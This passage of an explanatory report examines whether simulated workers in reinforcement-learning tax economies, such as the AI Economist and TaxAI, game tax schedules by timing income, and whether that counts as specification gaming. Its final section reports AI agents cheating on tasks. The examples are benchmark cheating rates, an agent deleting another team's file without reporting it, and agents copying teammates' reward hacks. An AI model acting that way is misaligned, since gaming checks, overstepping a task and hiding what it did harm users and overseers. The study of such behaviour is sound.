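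Packing is now less useful to many people in high-tax states. Congress raised the cap on the deduction for state and local taxes from $10,000 to about $40,000, so more of these people can itemize every year. The blogger lawwu (2025), who has packed gifts by making the next year's donations in December, concluded that this now makes less sense in most years. The floor gives even people who always itemize a small reason to pack, because they lose the deduction for gifts up to 0.5 percent of their income in each year they give. The couple in the example would keep $1,000 of deductions by skipping a year.

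#### How common packing is

No one seems to have published a count of the people who alternate in this way. The incentive became much more common in 2018, when a new tax law raised the standard deduction for couples from $12,700 to $24,000. The share of tax returns with itemized deductions fell from 31 percent in 2017 to 9 percent in 2020, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are itemized deductions and who claims them*. Many people whose gifts had always been deductible could now deduct them only by packing.

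Donor-advised funds make packing easier. A donor pays into an account at a charity, deducts the whole amount that year and recommends grants to other charities later, so those charities can still get a steady income. The number of these accounts more than doubled in the two years after the 2017 law. Packing may explain much of that growth, but people also open these accounts for other reasons.

Han, Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2024), in *Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving*, used a survey that followed 4,232 Americans to estimate that the law reduced giving by about $20 billion a year, and that about 20 percent of the drop in 2018 came from gifts that people had moved to another year. Donors had a reason to make their planned 2018 gifts in 2017, while the gifts were still deductible. Some earlier studies of similar reforms found little or no retiming, but another found a lot.

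This is evidence that donors can time their gifts, but not that they alternate between giving more one year and less the next. Alternation would also be hard to detect in the survey, which covers giving only in even-numbered years. A donor who concentrates gifts in every second year would appear either consistently generous or consistently ungenerous.

### The 2020 trial with people

In a 2020 trial, Zheng and colleagues gave people choices much closer to those of the simulated workers. They recruited groups of four through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to play the simplified game without trading. They divided the bracket cut-offs by three, so 160.725 coins became about 53.6 and 510.3 became 170.1.

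Zheng and colleagues trained the planner only on simulated workers and didn't retrain it for people. Its schedule still performed about as well as the Saez rates in these games, which they took as a preliminary sign that their method could be useful outside the simulation. But no one seems to have examined how participants timed their income, so the result provides little evidence about whether the schedule would still work if people shifted income to pay less tax.

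Some of the fixed schedules had falling rates, which gave participants an incentive to time their income. Whether they could use those rates depends on how much they earned. A game needed at least 1,000 coins to be included in the results, which is 25 coins per participant per year. In a game near that minimum, a typical participant would have needed to more than double a normal year's income to pass 53.6 coins. Participants in more productive games could have done so more easily.

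The test suggested for the simulated workers, which compares how much incomes vary under each schedule, could also use the 4,440 yearly incomes from the 111 games that the researchers kept. It would be particularly informative here because coins had no other use during the game, so nobody needed a steady income. If participants still didn't vary their income, they probably didn't notice the opportunity, couldn't plan for it in the time they had, or couldn't earn enough in one year.

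### People and simulated workers compared

| | People | Simulated workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wish for steady spending | Strong, unless they have savings or can borrow | None, since they buy only wood and stone |
| Control over timing | Wide for business owners, narrow for most employees | Wide, within the limits of materials, trade and 100 steps a year |
| Knowledge of the rates | Often poor, but governments announce many changes in advance | Exact for this year, none for next year |
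| Fees and paperwork | Advisers, records and forms | None |
| Legal limits | Rules on when income and deductions count | Only the rules built into the simulation |

In the Danish reform, 2.3 percent of high earners with financial assets worth less than a month's income postponed pay, compared with 3 percent of those with assets worth more than two months' income. Needing the money soon held some people back, but it can't explain why about 97 percent of the group with more savings didn't postpone their pay.

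Knowing the rules made a larger difference. In a telephone survey a year after the reform, Kreiner and colleagues asked people when it would have been best to receive extra pay, and whether postponing it was legal. Only 17 percent of the high earners answered both questions correctly. About 5.5 percent of this group shifted income, twice the overall rate, though the sample was small. Some of those who didn't probably had employers who wouldn't cooperate, an obstacle simulated workers don't face.

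People may also pass up a small saving to avoid paperwork. *How Taxing Is Tax Filing?* (Benzarti, 2017) found that US taxpayers give up tax savings to avoid the trouble of itemizing, and that this burden rises with income. For the couple in the example, $400 may not be worth the effort of keeping records and planning two years ahead. A simulated worker has no forms to fill in, so training can reward even a very small saving.

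The law also limits how much income people can shift. Danish employers could delay wages by at most six months. US donors can generally deduct cash gifts of up to 60 percent of their adjusted gross income in a year, though they can carry the rest forward for five years. In 2020 the UK government cut the lifetime limit on gains taxed at the owner-managers' 10 percent rate from £10 million to £1 million. The simulated planner cannot use rules like these against gaming.

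The simulated workers also get far more practice than people do. In the 2022 version, their shared network trained on about ten million tax years after the taxes began, while a Danish employee had one chance to benefit from the 2010 reform. But people have an advantage when rates are about to change. Danish employees had seven months between the vote and the tax cut to arrange a later payday, while a simulated worker gets no notice.

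## Tax strategies learned in other simulations

Simulated taxpayers outside the AI Economist have also learned to pay less tax, some by hiding profits, some by disguising the gain on a sale, and others by working and spending less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* lists "intertemporal tax avoidance" among the behaviours that emerged in the AI Economist. The papers on the simulations below report nothing similar, mostly because of how those simulations were designed.

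### A firm that hides profit

*Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael, 2018) trains a simulated firm to decide how much profit to hide from the tax authority. The tax rules are based on Greece's. The firm makes the same profit every year and owes a flat 24 percent of it in tax. An audit can reach back five years, and the firm then owes any missing tax plus a penalty that grows with each year of delay. In some versions, the government also offers an amnesty that lets the firm close a year to audits by paying 2.3 percent of that year's profit.

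The best choice depends on the firm's audit record and on what it hid in each of the last five years, which gives about 64 trillion combinations of situation and action. The researchers therefore used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the discounted utility that would follow from each action. The firm normally picks the action with the highest estimate. As a check, they trained a risk-neutral firm, whose exact solution they already knew. It hid as much as it could, which matched the exact solution, and its earnings came within 0.5 percent of the exact figure.

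A risk-averse firm hid less, unless it could count on an amnesty:

| Amnesty | Average share of profit hidden |
| --- | --- |
| Never | 29% |
| 20% chance each year | 40% |
| Every five years | 43% |
| Every year | 100% |

The 40 percent in the second row matches an estimate of tax evasion in Greece because Goumagias and colleagues chose the firm's risk aversion to produce that figure. The other rows show how the same firm responds to different rules. With an amnesty every year, it pays the 2.3 percent fee instead of the 24 percent tax.

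The firm also learned when to hide profit. Without an amnesty, it hid 27 percent of it in most years but 98 percent in a year when auditors were examining its last five returns. Auditors concentrate on firms that have gone five years without an audit, so its next audit was probably far off. The firm may also have hidden more because it was short of money, since a risk-averse firm values extra money most in its worst years. By the model's formula, a firm that has hidden 27 percent for five years owes about 46 percent of a year's profit in back tax and penalties. It ends the audit year with 36 percent of its profit if it hides the usual share and 53 percent if it hides nearly everything.

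When amnesties came every five years, the firm hid about 38 percent if the next one was three or four years away. It hid about 67 percent if the amnesty was closer and the firm had recently been audited. The firm was timing its evasion around the government's schedule of audits and amnesties. It couldn't have learned tax gaming, because it had no way to move profit between years, and doing so would have been pointless under a constant flat rate.

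### Schemes and audits that evolve together

*Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) simulates tax schemes and audit rules that adapt to each other. A scheme is a sequence of trades among two taxpayers and three partnerships, which own cash, a hotel, promissory notes and shares in one another. Most of the experiments concern a known scheme called iBOB.

In their example, Mr Jones owns most of a hotel through two layers of partnerships. His share of the sale price would be $198, and his share of the hotel's basis (roughly, its cost for tax purposes) is $119, so a sale would give him a taxable gain of $79. Before the sale, a family trust that he controls buys the partnership share with a $198 promissory note that is never meant to be paid. A provision of US partnership law then lets the trust raise its basis in the hotel to $198, which eliminates the taxable gain.

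The schemes improved through a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in a population and creates new ones by combining and altering them. Each scheme received the score

L · (1 − s)

where L is the loss it creates for tax purposes and s stands for the likelihood of an audit. A population of audit rules evolved alongside the schemes and received the opposite score. Each rule divided a fixed number of points among suspicious types of transaction.

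When no audit rule could detect iBOB, the search found it in 34 of 100 runs, and it then spread through the population. When the rules could detect every profitable type of scheme, none succeeded. In a third experiment, the researchers forced each audit rule to ignore one type of transaction. Schemes that the rules missed then spread, the rules slowly changed to detect them, and another gap opened. The cycle resembles the contest between tax advisers and auditors, but the researchers' restriction guaranteed that there would always be a gap.

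They had also supplied the parts the search needed to assemble iBOB. But the search adapted the scheme to a longer chain of partnerships and ignored a similar-looking variant that saves no tax. An earlier MIT thesis, *Simulating tax evasion using agent based modelling And evolutionary search* (2014), had used a genetic algorithm to recover iBOB and another known scheme, "Son of Boss".

Bhattacharya (2025), in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, used language models for both roles. The model that planned transactions consistently found iBOB, as well as variants more effective than those already known. The variants are better evidence of discovery, because the model's training data may have included descriptions of iBOB. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, tested language models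 directly on US tax law, without a simulated economy. The models had to check tax strategies, complete partial ones and devise new ones.

iBOB does involve a form of deferral, because tax on a promissory note falls due only when someone pays it. But Hemberg and colleagues describe no later tax years in which the note could come due. They score a scheme by its immediate tax effect, so postponing a tax forever is worth the same as never owing it. A search like this can find ways to make a gain disappear, but it can't weigh a high income this year against a low one next year.

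### Households in TaxAI

*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates an economy of up to 10,000 households in one-year steps. Households choose how many hours to work and how much to save, and they pay tax on their income, wealth and spending. The planner can change the income and wealth taxes every year.

In the TaxAI simulation, households trained with one reinforcement-learning method paid less tax and had higher utility than households that acted at random or followed a rule from an economic model. The paper reports this as "tax evasion behavior", but nobody in TaxAI can hide income, because the simulation calculates it from hours, wages and savings. The trained households also worked and spent less, which is enough to lower their taxes without evasion or shifting income between years.

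The paper's charts can't show whether individual households alternated between high and low incomes, because they show averages over all households, and one household's high income can offset another's low income. Mi and colleagues describe the richest households working more, then less, then more again, but these are stages of training, not years in a household's life.

#### A smooth tax schedule

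TaxAI has no brackets. The tax on an income i is

T(i) = i − (1 − τ) · i^(1−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

which gives a marginal rate of

1 − (1 − τ) · i^(−ξ)

The planner chooses τ, which sets the general level of the tax, and ξ, which sets how the marginal rate changes with income. If ξ is positive, the marginal rate rises with income, so the schedule is convex and a household pays more tax on uneven income than on the same total spread evenly. In an illustration, Mi and colleagues set τ to 0.2 and ξ to 0.05. At those values, a household that earns 100 in each of two years pays 66.2 in total, while one that earns 0 and then 200 pays 70.8. So the households that acted at random may have paid slightly more tax just because their hours varied.

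If ξ is zero, the tax is flat. Uneven income saves tax only if ξ is negative, and the paper doesn't say whether the planner can choose a negative value.

Even then, households would have little reason to alternate, because each extra hour of work in a year is more burdensome than the last. In TaxAI the burden rises with the cube of the hours worked, so working double hours one year and none the next is four times as burdensome as working steadily. With ξ at −0.05, a household that doubles its income raises the share it keeps of the last coin it earns by only 3.5 percent. For a household with a constant wage, no other income and enough savings to keep its spending steady, steady work is best unless ξ is below −2.

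Households could still gain by timing their income well if tax rates change from year to year. However, the household observations that Mi and colleagues list don't include the tax rates. In one training method they describe, households receive the planner's current choice, but the "evasion" result came from a different method. Households that can't see the rates would have to infer a tax cut from its effects on wages and other people's incomes.

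### Later work with the same tax formula

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, added a basic income to TaxAI and reported no tax avoidance. Sharma describes the tax structure as progressive, which implies a positive ξ, and also found that training seemed to settle on one of a few distinct tax policies, depending on the random numbers used. Anyone looking for tax gaming in such an economy would therefore need to check the learned schedule in every run, because some schedules might reward uneven income and others might not.

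The multi-group tax game of Guo and colleagues uses the same income tax formula, and its households again choose only their hours and savings. Each government keeps its rates for ten years at a time. Households see the current rates, but their listed observations don't include the time, so they can't easily tell whether a change is one year away or nine.

Guo and colleagues charted one episode in which the governments trained with their method changed the slope of the income tax over time. Households adjusted their saving early in the episode, but their working hours changed little, so there is no sign that they moved work into years with lower rates, though one episode is weak evidence. The paper reports the slope, ξ, on a normalized scale, so readers can't tell whether it was ever negative.

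### What timing strategies require

Workers can learn tax gaming only if the simulation has separate tax years, a reason to prefer one year's tax treatment to another's, and some way to move income between years. They must also look far enough ahead to connect a low income now with a lower tax bill later.

| Simulation | Separate tax years | Falling or changing rates | Way to move income | Foresight |
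| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Economist, Saez formula or learned planner | Yes | Yes | Stockpiling, or building at a different time | Several years |
| Goumagias and colleagues | Yes | No, flat and constant | None | Several years |
| Hemberg and colleagues | None described | None described | Promissory notes, but no later year | None |
| Mi and colleagues | Yes | Can change every year | Working at a different time | Several years |
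| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Can change every ten years | Working at a different time | Several years |

Tax rates that fall as income rises reward uneven income even if the rates never change. Rates that change over time help only workers that can observe and partly predict them, and TaxAI's households may have been unable to do either.

A stock of unsold goods makes it easier to move income between years, but people can also do it just by choosing when to work. In the life-cycle model by Brumm and colleagues, the people who alternated between working more and working less had no goods to stockpile, and they disliked long hours as much as TaxAI's households did. But their marginal tax rate dropped sharply once their earnings passed the payroll tax ceiling. A sudden drop can save enough tax to outweigh the extra burden of working unevenly, while a gradual decline can't.

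Lack of foresight doesn't explain why TaxAI's households showed no sign of shifting income between years, because a reward ten years away counts for 78 percent of an immediate one. In Gather-Trade-Build, a reward ten tax years away counts for 14 percent. Unlike TaxAI's households, the workers in the tax game by Karten and colleagues had no reason to plan beyond the current step.

Researchers could test these conditions in TaxAI with a different income tax. They could train households under a fixed schedule with one large drop in the marginal rate, show them the rates, and compare how much each household's hours vary from year to year with the variation under a flat tax that raises the same revenue. Using the same random numbers under both taxes would make a difference easier to detect. In Sharma's comparison of economies with and without a basic income, this made the confidence interval for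 the effect on wealth inequality nearly 80 percent narrower. If hours became more uneven among households that earn close to the drop, and stayed steady among those far below it, that would be good evidence of tax gaming in a second simulated economy.

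## Whether tax gaming is specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the wording of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. Tax gaming looks like an example, because a worker that alternates between high and low incomes obeys every tax rule and still pays less tax than a steady worker with the same total income. But Gather-Trade-Build has several specifications that could be gamed: the workers' reward and the planner's welfare goal, which the researchers wrote, and the tax rates, which the planner sets.

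### What the term means

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the block. Stacking the block would have raised that face, but the arm learned to turn the block upside down instead, which also raised it and was easier.

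Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to the reward, because the learning algorithm worked as intended. For someone testing the algorithm, specification gaming is even a good sign. The researchers also trace some cases to designers' unstated assumptions. One simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking, because its designer had misjudged what the simulated physics would allow.

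Other unexpected solutions are welcome, such as a move AlphaGo played in its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which astonished experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Applying the label "specification gaming" therefore requires knowing what the designer wanted.

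In reinforcement learning the problem often goes by the name reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it a formal definition. They compare the true reward, which measures what the designer cares about, with a proxy reward, which training uses in its place. J(π) is the total discounted reward that a policy π earns on average. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

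J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

so that switching from π to π′ improves the proxy while making the true outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom equally but not the kitchen, it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that the owner prefers. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but a small change can make it unsafe.

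### Nothing in the workers' reward is gamed

A worker's reward is the change in its own utility, and utility is by definition the worker's intended objective. The proxy and the true reward are therefore the same function, so they rank any two policies the same way. A worker that lowers its tax by shifting income is doing what it is rewarded for.

The researchers also got the behavior they wanted from the workers. They set out to simulate rational taxpayers, and in 2020 Zheng and colleagues presented the gaming as a sign of how rich their simulation was. From their point of view, the gaming is closer to AlphaGo's surprising move than to the flipped block.

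Discounting is the one possible source of a gap between the reward and the true goal. In the earlier example, a builder that makes 20 houses over two years ends with more coin if it spends the first year only stocking up than if it works steadily, but stocking up has a lower discounted value. If the true goal were utility at the end of the episode, the discounted reward would be hackable. But discounting favours the plan that pays more tax here, so it discourages tax gaming. Zheng and colleagues also define a rational worker as one that maximizes discounted utility, so by their definition there is no gap.

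### The tax schedule as the gamed specification

The workers exploit the tax schedule, which uses yearly income as a proxy for ability to pay. In the two-year example with rates of 60 and 20 percent, a builder with uneven income pays less tax than one with steady income, although both can afford the same amount. Like the arm that flipped the block, the builder with uneven income has changed the measured quantity without changing what it was meant to measure.

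The label fits well here, and the case for it is strongest under the Saez formula. Saez derived his formula for people who choose once, in a single period, how much to work. Applying it to ten separate tax years assumes that nobody can move income between them, which is false in Gather-Trade-Build. This is the same kind of mistake as misjudging the physics of a simulated robot. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that a slight error in a specification matters more as learning algorithms improve, since a weak algorithm may never find the loophole. That applies here too, because workers that couldn't plan across years would pay closer to the tax due on a steady income.

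The first of three difficulties with the label is that nobody gave the workers the job of paying tax, whereas the arm's designers gave it the job of stacking blocks. For the workers, the tax schedule is a list of prices, and shifting income between years is like buying two loaves every second day from a shop that sells one loaf for 3 coins and two for 4. The shop has little reason to object to customers who do this.

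Ordinary responses to tax also follow the tax schedule as written and reduce revenue. A builder that makes fewer houses because the marginal rate is high pays less tax than if it hadn't reacted, but economists treat this as a normal effect of taxation. Shifting income is different because the worker can lower its tax bill without producing less. That is a reason to give it a separate name, but it doesn't show that the planner's purpose has failed.

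The formal definition of hackability doesn't settle the matter either, because almost any pair of rewards meets it. If a worker's utility is the proxy and social welfare is the true reward, the pair is hackable, but so are the utilities of any two people with different interests. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and two sums with different weights will usually rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

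#### Where the law helps

Tax gaming is legal avoidance rather than evasion, so it satisfies the letter of the tax rules, but this only partly settles whether it is specification gaming.

But lawmakers want some legal tax savings. A person who gives more to charity because gifts are deductible pays less tax and does what the deduction is meant to encourage. Making two years' worth of the usual gifts in one year also lowers the tax, but doesn't increase the amount given. Since both are legal, whether either is gaming the deduction depends on its purpose. Likewise, whether a builder that alternates between high and low incomes is gaming the tax depends on the purpose of the tax.

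### Three other descriptions

Economists and computer scientists have other terms for rules that people exploit. In some respects, these terms fit the simulated economy better than "specification gaming" does, because they assume several parties with different goals.

#### Incentive compatibility

A rule is incentive compatible if each participant does best by behaving truthfully. For example, in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Zheng and colleagues point out that designers of such auctions don't have to train simulated bidders, because they already know the best behaviour.

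The planner faces a version of this problem because it can't observe skill. It would tax skilled workers more if it could, but it can tax only income, and a skilled worker can always earn as little as an unskilled one. In the standard single-period theory of income taxation, the government has to let skilled people keep enough of their income that they don't want to do this. Over ten years, a builder can also imitate a gatherer in some years and earn a great deal in the others.

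Calling this a failure of incentive compatibility puts the fault in the tax rule and suggests the remedy, which is to make the intended behaviour worthwhile. Cumulative averaging, for example, would remove the tax advantage of an uneven income. But the description applies only if there is an intended behaviour. Zheng and colleagues represent the incentive constraints by letting workers do whatever is best for them, and in that sense no schedule can violate the constraints.

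#### Adversarial Goodhart effects

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 list, which Skalse and colleagues cite, gives four mechanisms behind the law. In the one they call adversarial, other parties with their own goals exploit the measure because someone is using it. These parties don't have to be hostile. The workers, for example, gain nothing from low social welfare and lose part of their rebates when revenue falls.

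If this description is right, a worker's yearly income should be a fairly good guide to its skill without taxes, and a worse one under a tax that rewards uneven income, since the best builder will sometimes earn less than a gatherer. Researchers could use the public episode logs to count how often the most skilled worker has the highest income of the year with no tax, under the US-style schedule and under the Saez formula. A clear drop under the Saez formula alone would show that income becomes a worse measure of skill because of how the planner uses it. This test doesn't use tax bills, so it avoids the problem that accidental variation in income also produces tax savings.

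#### Strategic classification

In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) turned this kind of gaming into a mathematical problem. They define gaming as getting an unintended advantage in a way that is neither dishonest nor against the rules. This describes the workers' behaviour well if the advantage is unintended. In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

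In the formal game, a player called Jury publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each applicant. A second player, Contestant, can then change an applicant's features from x to Δ(x) at a cost c. Their average payoffs are

Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x)

Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x))

where h(x) is the correct decision based on the original features. Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

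Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 50 books, and each book costs 0.04. If it announces that cut-off, nearly every family can afford to buy enough books to get in. If it asks for 100 books instead, a family with 50 would have to spend exactly 2 on 50 more and doesn't bother, while a family with 51 buys 49 and gets in. The school now admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their families have gamed the rule and still spend money on books they don't read.

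This example matters for the tax problem because a rule can work as intended even when people game it, if its designer allowed for the gaming. Hardt and colleagues also tested the idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A classifier that anticipated how spammers would adapt beat a standard one, even when spammers adapted only a little and the researchers had misjudged how hard it was for them to adapt.

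The comparison with taxes has limits. Jury's objective depends only on correct decisions, while the planner's also depends on how much the workers produce, and income has real value besides signaling skill. Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues proved that in general even getting close to the best classifier is intractable unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as part of a wider problem, in which predictions change what they are meant to predict, and proves under a similar assumption that no efficient algorithm can in general find even a locally best classifier. These worst-case results about classifiers don't apply directly to seven tax rates, but they give some reason not to assume that the planner's training found the best schedule.

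### A fault or an accepted price

Whether the lost revenue counts as a fault depends on what the planner was meant to do. A neural network has no purpose behind its training goal that we could consult, the way a court might consult a legislature's debates. The learned planner's goal is social welfare, measured after the workers have responded, with no term for revenue or for how steady each worker's income is from year to year.

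From this standpoint, the smoothed-income benchmark describes an outcome the planner could never have achieved, because it combines the planner's schedule with workers that don't respond to it. Any schedule the planner chooses comes with the responses it causes. If the low rates above 160 coins add more to welfare than gaming takes away, the lost revenue is worth accepting, and the planner would be like the school that asks for 100 books.

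This defence works only if training found a good tax schedule, and the published results don't show whether it did. If the planner could have chosen a schedule that gave higher welfare, the lost revenue is at least partly a failure of training, but the specification would still be sound.

The Saez formula is harder to defend because its derivation leaves out the timing of income. But in 2022 Zheng and colleagues chose the best elasticity using workers who were free to shift income between years, so that choice accounts for some of the gaming, although the formula's shape does not.

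Reward hacking can also be defined by its result. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), it occurs when a policy trained on a reasonable proxy earns a lower true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. One can apply the same threshold to taxes, with the US-style schedule as the base because workers can't game it.

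The learned planner meets this standard. Even with gaming, welfare was higher under it than under the US-style schedule in every setting, though in one ten-worker economy the difference in equality times productivity was not statistically significant. The Saez formula always beat the US-style schedule on utilitarian welfare but often lost to it on equality times productivity. Those losses may have causes other than gaming, so falling below the threshold wouldn't prove that gaming was responsible.

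The last candidate for a misspecification is the decision to tax each year separately, which the researchers made and the planner couldn't change. Zheng and colleagues limited the planner to yearly rates in fixed brackets so that they could compare its schedules with real ones, and gaming didn't prevent that comparison. If they had been trying to design the best possible tax system, the yearly rule would be the most likely misspecification.

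### Could the planner game its own goal?

The planner is also a learning program with a reward that people wrote. If it learned to raise equality times productivity in a way that made the economy worse by the standards of Zheng and colleagues, who designed the reward, that would be specification gaming in the usual sense.

The planner's goal allows this because it measures only coin. Suppose four workers each do 20 more units of labour and end an episode with 550 coins instead of 500. Equality stays perfect and productivity rises by 10 percent, so the planner scores 10 percent higher on its goal. Under the workers' utility function, the extra coin is worth only about 12 units to each worker, so each is about 8 units worse off.

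The goal gives no weight to the richest worker's coin, so destroying most of it can leave the score unchanged. If four workers hold 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 coins, equality times productivity is about 667, and it stays about 667 if 700 of the richest worker's coins are destroyed.

The planner's goal also leaves out stocks of wood and stone, which connects this problem to tax gaming. When a builder buys materials, the gatherers' coin rises at once and the planner's goal rises with it, even if the materials lie unused for a year. In the earlier example, each house's worth of materials added 8 to the goal. A builder that buys materials for ten of its houses a year early therefore brings forward a gain of 80, which adds about 13 to the planner's discounted reward. If it also builds five houses in the first year and 15 in the second, it pays 40 coins less tax than under steady work, which lowers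 the planner's discounted reward by about 37. This particular plan therefore lowers the planner's reward overall, but the reward understates the loss from the gaming.

The Saez formula scores higher than the US-style schedule on utilitarian welfare but lower on equality times productivity. This is a reversal of the kind that Skalse and colleagues define, because the schedules rank in opposite orders under the two goals. The researchers tuned the formula separately for each goal, so the two comparisons may involve different Saez rates. That doesn't remove the reversal, because the rates tuned for utilitarian welfare should do no better on equality times productivity than the rates tuned for that goal, which already scored lower than the US-style schedule. The two goals are therefore hackable in practice, and a planner that maximizes one can end up worse on the other.

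It is less clear whether this happened. With four workers, the planner learned similar schedules for both goals, which left it little to exploit, though the schedules differed with ten workers. A fair test would score the planner trained on equality times productivity by the workers' utilities, and check whether it did worse than the free market or the US-style schedule. Interpreting either result would also require treating utilitarian welfare as the true goal, but the researchers offer the two goals as alternatives.

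The workers provide some protection because they choose their own labour, so the planner can't order them to build until they are exhausted. It can only make extra work more attractive, for example by taking coin from a builder so that each further coin is worth more to the builder. A worker will still refuse labour that would lower its utility by more than the coin earned would raise it.

### AI agents that cheat on their tasks

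The term specification gaming is now used most often for AI models that carry out tasks such as programming. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8 percent of runs across 25 scenarios, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

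Faisal describes a scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent was working for the user, and it met the stated target in a way that any user would have objected to. The workers in Gather-Trade-Build, by contrast, do not work for the planner. They owe it the tax that the schedule sets, which they pay in full.

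Definitions of cheating vary in breadth. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts actions that leave the permitted scope of the task or break an explicit rule. Under that definition, the workers cannot cheat, because the simulation offers them no forbidden action. They avoid tax lawfully, whereas much of what these tests count as cheating is closer to evasion.

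Researchers can't tell from a worker's tax saving whether the worker was responding to the tax, just as they can't tell from an agent's score whether it cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. Researchers could plant a loophole in the tax rules too. They could exempt a worker from tax in any year when it earns more than 300 coins after earning less than 5 the year before, and let each worker see its previous year's income. Few workers would produce that pattern by chance, and runs without the exemption would show how few. If the pattern became common with the exemption, the workers would have to be planning across years.

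Another similarity is that one discovery can become everyone's behaviour, though it spreads differently. In the tax simulation, all workers share a network, so training passes on whatever any of them finds. AI agents can pick up a trick just by seeing it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated, and 34 percent still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In the tax simulation, by contrast, closing the loophole should be enough to end the behaviour, because further training would stop rewarding uneven income.

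Tax gaming and specification gaming differ most in their remedies. A developer can train an agent to respect what its user wants, and the large gaps between models in Gray Swan's results suggest that such efforts can help. Training the simulated workers to follow the spirit of the tax schedule would defeat the purpose of the simulation, which is to test how a tax performs when people act in their own interest. The researchers therefore have to change the tax rule or accept its drawbacks.
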